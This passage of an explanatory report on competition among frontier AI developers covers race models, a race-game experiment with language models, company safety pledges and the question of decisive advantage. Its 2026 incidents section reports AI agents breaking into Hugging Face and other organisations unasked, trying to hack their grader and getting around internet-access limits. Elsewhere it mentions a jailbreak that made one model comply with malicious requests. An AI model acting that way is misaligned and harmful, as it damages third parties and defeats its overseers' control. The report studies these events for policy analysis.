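The threat only works if a firm can see that its rival has sped up. Because companies often keep their best models in-house for a while, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals can't see the capability until it is deployed. A firm can race unnoticed during the delay and build a lead that its rival can't erase. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, their formula implies that firms could tolerate a delay about seven times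 as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

This gives companies a reason to let outsiders see their unreleased work. An embedded evaluator, an outside expert with employee-like access, could reduce or remove the delay. Armstrong and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice, since information usually makes the race in their model more dangerous. But teams in that model choose a level of safety once and can't react to each other, so knowing that a rival is close behind can only tempt them to cut corners. When firms can respond, they can use the same information to punish a rival for speeding up, which deters it from doing so. Companies watch one another over years, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond is more realistic until the very end of a race.

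States also watch one another. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of interactions, perhaps for this reason. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries.

### How much speed does competition add?

Most of these models show the direction of an incentive but not its strength. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies that strength for three competing companies. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates.

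Two forces make the companies go faster than they would under a common rule that was best for all of them. First, each company counts only a third of the danger its own research creates, because the other two bear the rest. Second, the companies are competing for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning. The table shows what happens when each force is removed in turn. The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula.

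| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

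How much of the risk each force causes depends on which one you remove first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the level under the common rule. If companies already count all the danger from their own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The two forces multiply each other, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take three times as much of it for the same gain.

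Gan also measures the incentives by how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. Under the common rule, the delay must reduce cumulative hazard, which is roughly the same as probability when both are small, by 0.25 percentage points. A company that ignores the others' share of the danger requires a reduction of 0.75 points, and one that is also competing for the prize requires 8.3.

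These figures describe a scenario and do not measure the real race. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan then assumed that racing companies would spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them do so. Gan therefore attributes to the contest all the speed that nothing else in the model explains. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

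The other results are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting risk. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. If one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A common rule doesn't have to almost stop capability research, as the one in the table does. The best rule that delays completion by no more than a year lowers the risk to 47%.

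### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict, at least for small stakes. In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared language models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study by Domingos and Han. Two players represent companies developing AI. In each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe without knowing what the other will choose. Safe moves a player one step forward, and Unsafe moves it one and a half steps. Unsafe also pays more in every round:

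| | Other player chooses Safe | Other player chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each round that follows. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the players split them if they are tied. But the winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including what it earned during the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

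In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with the maximum risk at 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect only 6.8 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who never does can expect 99.4, because one step and a half is enough to win the whole prize. Each player therefore has a strong reason to take a little more risk than the other, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With the maximum at 10%, the dilemma disappears, because two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61.2 points each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

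People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The language models differed enormously:

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The comparison covers 340 sequences of play by people and 420 by seven models, 60 from each. People also varied far more than most models did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into 11 common patterns, they found all 11 among the people. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two patterns, each of which began with both players choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but about half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns. A researcher who used one model in place of human decision-makers could therefore get the average right and still misjudge how a race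 would unfold.

Models also may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better. Still, a low rate of Unsafe choices could reflect a habit of picking the option labeled "safe" rather than a considered strategy, so it is weak evidence of how those models would behave in a real race.

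A game-theoretic benchmark based on Domingos and Han's work predicts that players will choose Unsafe 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 2% of the time when it is 90%. Domingos and Han found no clear difference in how people played the two versions. The other player's last choice was the best predictor of a person's next one. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that competitors respond to each other, and suggests that people respond more to a rival's conduct than to the size of the risk. However, the participants were playing a short game for points and didn't have to answer to colleagues, regulators or shareholders.

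### If the assumptions are wrong

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger arises only because precautions slow teams down. If they didn't, every team would take all of them. Some precautions may slow companies very little, since customers also want models that do what they are told. But safety research also takes time, and a company that spends more on it can still move too fast. In Gan's model, companies spend 5% of their compute on safety. If they all had to spend 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because they would respond to the lower danger by racing faster. With a common rule on speed as well, the same spending would reduce the probability to 4%. For this reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to slow the race.

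The case for slowing down also assumes that people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. When Gan removes safety learning from the model, delay only means living with dangerous systems for longer. The racing companies would then not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

Tan's result depends heavily on the winner taking almost all of the prize. In the example with a prize threshold of 12.5, giving the follower 10% of the prize raises the threshold only to 15.6, while the break-even value is about 42. Giving the follower 40% raises both to 62.5, which closes the suicide region between them. A large enough share for the follower can therefore remove the reason to deploy at a loss, though a small share makes little difference.

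Companies also race in models where the prize is less extreme. In Gan's model, a company that is a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has only a 55% chance of winning. Halving the effect of a head start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If every company published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, only profits that depend on who is ahead, and racing is still an equilibrium unless the hazard is high. Ordinary commercial rivalry is enough to start a race, though a contest for lasting dominance would make it worse.

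The remaining assumption is that a disaster would strike everyone. If it ruined only the company or state that caused it, the follower in Tan's example would lose nothing by waiting. A state would then deploy only when the prize was worth more than 37.5, and the suicide region would disappear. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, which would have a similar effect. Tan acknowledges that nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but developers can't tell in advance whether a failure would be that bad, so liability could still deter them. However, competitors may not be cautious even when the risk falls only on them. In the race game, only the winner could suffer a setback, and people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

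A shared danger can also help firms hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can risk pausing partly because its rival doesn't want a disaster either. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other 0.3. The second firm would expect to do better by racing than by pacing, even if its rival raced too. The threat of a race would not deter it, and letting evaluators into both companies would only confirm that it was racing. It would pace only if it came to see the danger as greater or if someone forced it to.

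## How have AI companies behaved under competition?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened promises that could have made them slow down or step aside for safety, and Anthropic gave competition as a main reason. This is roughly what the models of racing predict. But in the second half of 2026, when their rivals were close, both companies also held back, usually for a matter of weeks. It is hard to say how much of their behavior competition explains, because much of the evidence is the companies' own accounts.

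### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. The details would be settled case by case, but the charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In theory, such a promise makes a race safer, because a company that plans to join the winner has less to lose by coming second and so has less reason to cut corners on safety.

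The promise was always easy to avoid, though. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI. The clause also applies only to a project that gets close before OpenAI does, so OpenAI doesn't have to act on it while it believes it is ahead. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI. If they were right, a competitor a few months behind would easily meet the two-year condition, but OpenAI could still say it had got there first.

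OpenAI used to cite the clause as a safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways OpenAI's structure gave it good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left the clause out. Altman wrote in April that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

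Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may overstate the change, since Altman did not withdraw the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June. But his new wording doesn't specify when OpenAI would have to act, and it would let OpenAI collaborate with a rival while continuing its own attempt to build AGI. Competition is one possible reason for the change. Another is that Altman says he doesn't want a handful of companies to control superintelligence, which fits badly with a promise to help whichever project is ahead.

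### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved some of the most demanding measures to the second category, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

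Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. The first three rows of this table summarize Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the last row follows from them. A "highly capable" model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
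| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures | To delay until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close and have weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. But the case where it no longer promises to wait is the one in the last row, where the models predict that companies will cut corners. Anthropic argues that if it paused while careless rivals went ahead, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do. A race starts the same way in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is moderate.

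Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of measuring danger. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Some of the safeguards may also be more than any one company can achieve alone. RAND says its standard for stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" to meet.

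The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that it always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the policy's second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Even before the change, they thought a pause was unlikely. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

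Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In Anthropic's defense, the promise it gave up was about future models, and it did not lower any safeguard already in place. But by its own account, its models at the time had "clearly approached" some of the thresholds.

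### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. They also tried to break into the system grading their work. According to Amodei, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Three other companies then disclosed similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents with their dates.

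| Company | Disclosed | What its AI did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | July 30 | Broke into three organizations, which Anthropic did not name |
| Meta | August 5 | Broke into another company |
| Google | September 18 | Broke into three companies, in May |

Amodei, writing before Google's disclosure, called the other incidents less severe than OpenAI's. He worries mainly about later models. He thinks that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

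There is little evidence that haste caused these incidents. Google's and Meta's models were taking part in tests of their cybersecurity capabilities, and Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. A company that skipped safety work to save time would have run fewer such tests. Competition could still have made companies careless about how they set the tests up. Meta said a "misconfiguration" during testing by an outside firm, Irregular, gave its model access to the internet. A rushed team might make that mistake, but so might an unhurried team that had never tested such a capable model before.

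The disclosures are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI did, and Google disclosed its own four months after the event, following an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. The cluster of reports in the summer may partly reflect how hard people were looking. Companies could also stay quiet for fear of losing customers to rivals, in which case competition would make incidents look rarer than they are.

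People inside the companies describe pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February and wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he believes Anthropic is trying its best, Curi and colleagues report.

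These insiders know far more than outsiders about how their companies make decisions, and their statements are the best evidence that this pressure is real. But they describe the pressure in general terms and don't connect any of the incidents to a decision to save time.

### What holding back cost

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. It announced on August 18 that it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, so the pause can't have set OpenAI back much. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access.

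OpenAI's next decision was more expensive. On September 28 it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU. This meant giving up a new flagship model while Anthropic and Google were close behind or ahead, which suggests that competition doesn't always override caution. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to halt the rollout, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product and another public break-in would have hurt its business. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so the gap between flagships was about three months at most.

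On November 30, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. News reports differ on what has stopped. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, describes only the delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause on the general release of new advanced models.

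Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because, by his estimate, only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, it is also giving up progress that once took 12 weeks.

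In practice the loss should be smaller. Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company had also released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it had a new product to sell in the meantime.

Anthropic's staffing changes may be a larger sacrifice than the delay, because they could continue after training restarts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

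Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. This is weak evidence that a company can slow down without investors punishing it, at least when the slowdown is short and the company is doing well. Investors may have been reacting to other news that day, or may have thought the delay trivial.

### Why the record can't prove that competition is to blame

We don't know how competition affects safety, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been rivals for years and we can't see how they would behave without it. Their models also became much more capable as competition intensified. More capable agents can do more damage when a test goes wrong, so incidents might have increased in 2026 even if a single cautious company had developed all the models.

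The companies' explanations don't settle the matter either, because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has a reason to blame its rivals. Governments also put pressure on companies. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", so even an American company with no domestic rival would have faced demands to move quickly.

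The pauses are just as ambiguous. They show that companies sometimes hold back despite competition, but not how long they would have waited without it. Internal schedules would be better evidence. If a company repeatedly shortened its safety tests when a rival was about to release a model, and not at other times, the pattern would be hard to explain without competition.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders argue that competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "race to the top". He says it means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

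Amodei's main example is recruitment. If a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the researcher to tell the other companies why they lost. After a few of these messages, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the press. Published safety research can also help everyone, because rivals can adopt it.

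The best evidence for the theory is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted one, according to Williams and Freund, and the frameworks had helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some of these companies might have acted anyway as concern about AI grew, but the order of events fits Amodei's account.

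The same influence can work in reverse. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat in version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The practice that spread most easily was publishing a document in which each company largely judges itself, a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

The main reply to Amodei is that Anthropic also speeds up the race it is trying to make safer. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a leading company has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the first race does not make up for the second. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place,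 as Amodei admits.

Anthropic's work at the frontier directly speeds up its rivals in at least one way, because they can distill its models. It may also make building AI seem more respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, as saying that if people who worry about AI are building it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

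Whether the strategy reduces risk overall depends on how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google would have reached today's capabilities about as soon without it, Anthropic's influence on safety is mostly a gain. If Anthropic brought those capabilities forward by a year, better frameworks are unlikely to make up for the lost time. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The case for Anthropic was probably stronger when it was following OpenAI than now that its own research has sped up so much.

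### Commercial motives and the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after the largest initial public offering on record. The company raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion. That same day, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, Nolan reports.

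Some critics think Anthropic's warnings serve its business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it scares people into supporting rules that will hold back its competitors. Albergotti found the accusation convenient for Sacks's side and judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it".

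Karpf (2026) makes a more careful criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepting that Amodei is sincere but arguing that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. As Karpf put it in September, Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The point about priorities is fair, but a company can profit from a rule that also makes everyone safer. Amodei replies to such critics that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

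Anthropic has some formal protection from its shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to balance their interests with the public good, but few such companies are publicly traded and none is nearly as large, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can in principle delay or stop the release of a model. Tangermann's *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026) quotes several people who doubt that the trust will restrain the company, including a former employee who thinks the trust has no "meaningful power".

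The November delay does not show who is right, because neither the founders nor the trustees had to choose between safety and profit. The delay was consistent with Anthropic's principles, and the company's shareholders became richer the same day. An extension in January would be a better test, especially if a rival had just released a stronger model and Anthropic's share price was falling.

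## Would the first to build AGI gain a lasting advantage?

The first to build AGI would probably gain a valuable head start, but it would last only if the lead grew faster than rivals could copy or steal the work. People who favor racing think this is likely enough to justify a good deal of risk. They argue that a country with a small lead would automate AI research before its rivals, use the automated research to widen its lead, and gain economic or military dominance as a result. Each step is possible, though the last has the least evidence. All three are most likely to happen if AI advances very fast, which is also when its developers are most likely to lose control of it.

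### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a lead could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had military technology decades ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

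Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable that power's submarines and missile launchers. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination".

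He also argued that a lead makes AI safer. A country that is far ahead can use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check its systems. A country only two months ahead would lose its lead if it paused that long. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side would gain so much by breaking it.

Anthropic made a more modest case in May 2026. It wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, but it expects a continuing contest with no definite end. In its view, the main benefit of leading is getting each new capability first. For example, its Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities without human help, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the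 Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

Anthropic also worries that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results by 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

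The US government has made similar claims. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These slogans don't make clear whether the winner would gain dominance, as Aschenbrenner thought, or an early start on each new capability, as Anthropic thinks. An early start is worth much less than dominance, so it justifies taking much less risk.

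### From a small lead to a large one

Automated research could make a lead much more valuable without making it any longer. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and its research becomes ten times as fast once AI can do it. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made what would have been five years of progress at the old pace. The follower then speeds up tenfold too, but it is still six months behind. After that, the gap in capability grows if each advance makes the next one easier, and shrinks if each makes the next one harder.

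Aschenbrenner assumed roughly a tenfold speedup when he imagined a century of progress in a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years equals the 20 to 30 years of military progress in his Gulf War example. A lead of half a year, about what the United States has over China now, equals only five years of progress. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the same half-year lead equals one year. Even these are high estimates, because they assume that weapons, which people have to build and test, improve as fast as AI does.

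Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modeled when an economic lead in AGI would grow and when it would fade. The leader in this RAND study has better AI than the follower and uses it more widely. Imitation shrinks the technology gap at a rate *a* and the usage gap at a rate *b*. But wider use also teaches the leader how to improve its AI, with strength *β*, and better AI encourages wider use, with strength *ρ*. If chips are plentiful, the lead grows when

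*βρ* > *ab*.

In one of Sytsma's scenarios, AI progress stalls. *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1, and *a* and *b* are both 0.25, so *βρ* (0.005) is less than *ab* (0.0625) and the follower catches up. In another, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and *a* and *b* are both 0.2, so *βρ* (0.81) is greater than *ab* (0.04) and the lead keeps growing, even though AI never improves itself.

Sytsma then ran the model thousands of times with randomly chosen values. The lead kept growing in about 80% of runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of runs with such a gap only from 46% to 62%.

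These percentages depend on the values Sytsma allowed, so they are not probabilities. In about five-eighths of the range for the technology gap, a lead in technology is self-reinforcing, as in an intelligence explosion. Runs in that part of the range produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore expect far fewer extreme outcomes. The model also assumes that AGI can replace any worker and that nobody loses control of it.

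Even with an intelligence explosion, the 100-fold gap took about ten years to develop on average, but late responses rarely prevented it. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented 68% of the 100-fold gaps when there was no intelligence explosion, but only 6% when there was one.

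### Theft and imitation

A rival doesn't need to repeat the leader's research if it can steal the model. On a common five-level scale of security, the top level would stop a capable state's highest-priority operations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three and couldn't reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. China would presumably try the same if the United States got it first.

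Aschenbrenner thought China could easily infiltrate American AI companies, steal an automated researcher and overtake the United States by being less careful. His case for racing therefore depends on security that the companies probably don't have. Without it, faster American progress would also speed up China's.

Theft wouldn't remove every advantage, though. A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and a country with five times as much compute can run about five times as many automated researchers. The leader would also keep improving its model, so the thief would have to steal again or do good research of its own.

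Events since 2024 suggest that knowledge spreads more easily than hardware. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to have much better algorithms within a few years, unless China stole them, and doubted that chips would be China's main constraint. But Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones, and their developers complain mostly about a shortage of chips. A lasting lead might therefore depend more on data centers and chip factories than on discoveries. Sytsma's model gives this some support, because when an extreme gap arose without an intelligence explosion, the leader had nearly always got there by reinvesting its income in hardware.

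A leader could also keep its best model secret, which would stop rivals from distilling it. But the leader would then give up the revenue from selling access and would learn less from customers. In Sytsma's terms, secrecy would lower *a* but might also lower *β*.

### How capability becomes power

A state that built AGI would still have to put it to use. In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes identifies five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control and political effects. Each can fail to help the leading state, and some can harm it.

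*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Compound growth makes this conceivable. If two economies start equal and one grows 26% a year relative to the other, it will be 100 times as large after 20 years. But AI can't produce such growth through ideas alone. Companies also need electricity, materials and factories, and they have to get new products through procurement and production. Other countries might also interfere before the gap became that large, a possibility the analysis sets aside.

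A country could gain influence over information by supplying the AI that people elsewhere use for news and advice, because its government could shape what they read. Anthropic fears that cheap Chinese models running in Chinese-built data centers could give Beijing this kind of influence even if American models were better. So the country with the best AI might not have the most influence. Governments can limit this influence by blocking foreign systems, and users can limit it by modifying open-weight models.

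Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on military power. OpenAI points out that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, for example, was designed for merchant ships but transformed naval warfare. However, Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?* emphasizes that AI's effect on war will depend on the organizations that adopt and adapt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast AI could produce them.

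Nuclear arsenals would be especially hard for the leader to overcome, because an attacker has to destroy nearly all of the weapons at once. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of a country's 100 warheads, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. The defender can also respond to new threats with countermeasures, and the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some of them. The experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction, which might leave the leader less secure than before.

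Loss of control could leave no one with the advantage, because a country has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can direct the systems that provide it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point against the claim that an intelligence explosion would guarantee dominance. Such an explosion would quickly increase the leader's capabilities but leave less time to ensure that anyone still controlled them.

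The political effects are the hardest to predict. AGI could put many people out of work, and a country that handled this badly might become poorer or more divided while its AI improved. CNAS recommends programs to cushion the effects on society. Anthropic treats political stability as one of four fronts in the contest with China, and a country could lose on that front even if it built AGI first.

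### Is winning worth the risk?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, partly because winning may bring less than its supporters expect. They doubt that AI suddenly provides dominance at a single level of capability. If capability rises in small steps, an AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A winner would then need a large lead, which would be hard to get while rivals could copy, steal or sabotage its work.

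They illustrate the choice with payoffs for two countries. Only the ranking of the numbers is meant to be taken seriously.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs as supporters of racing see them | Payoffs after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

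With the original payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone because it may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

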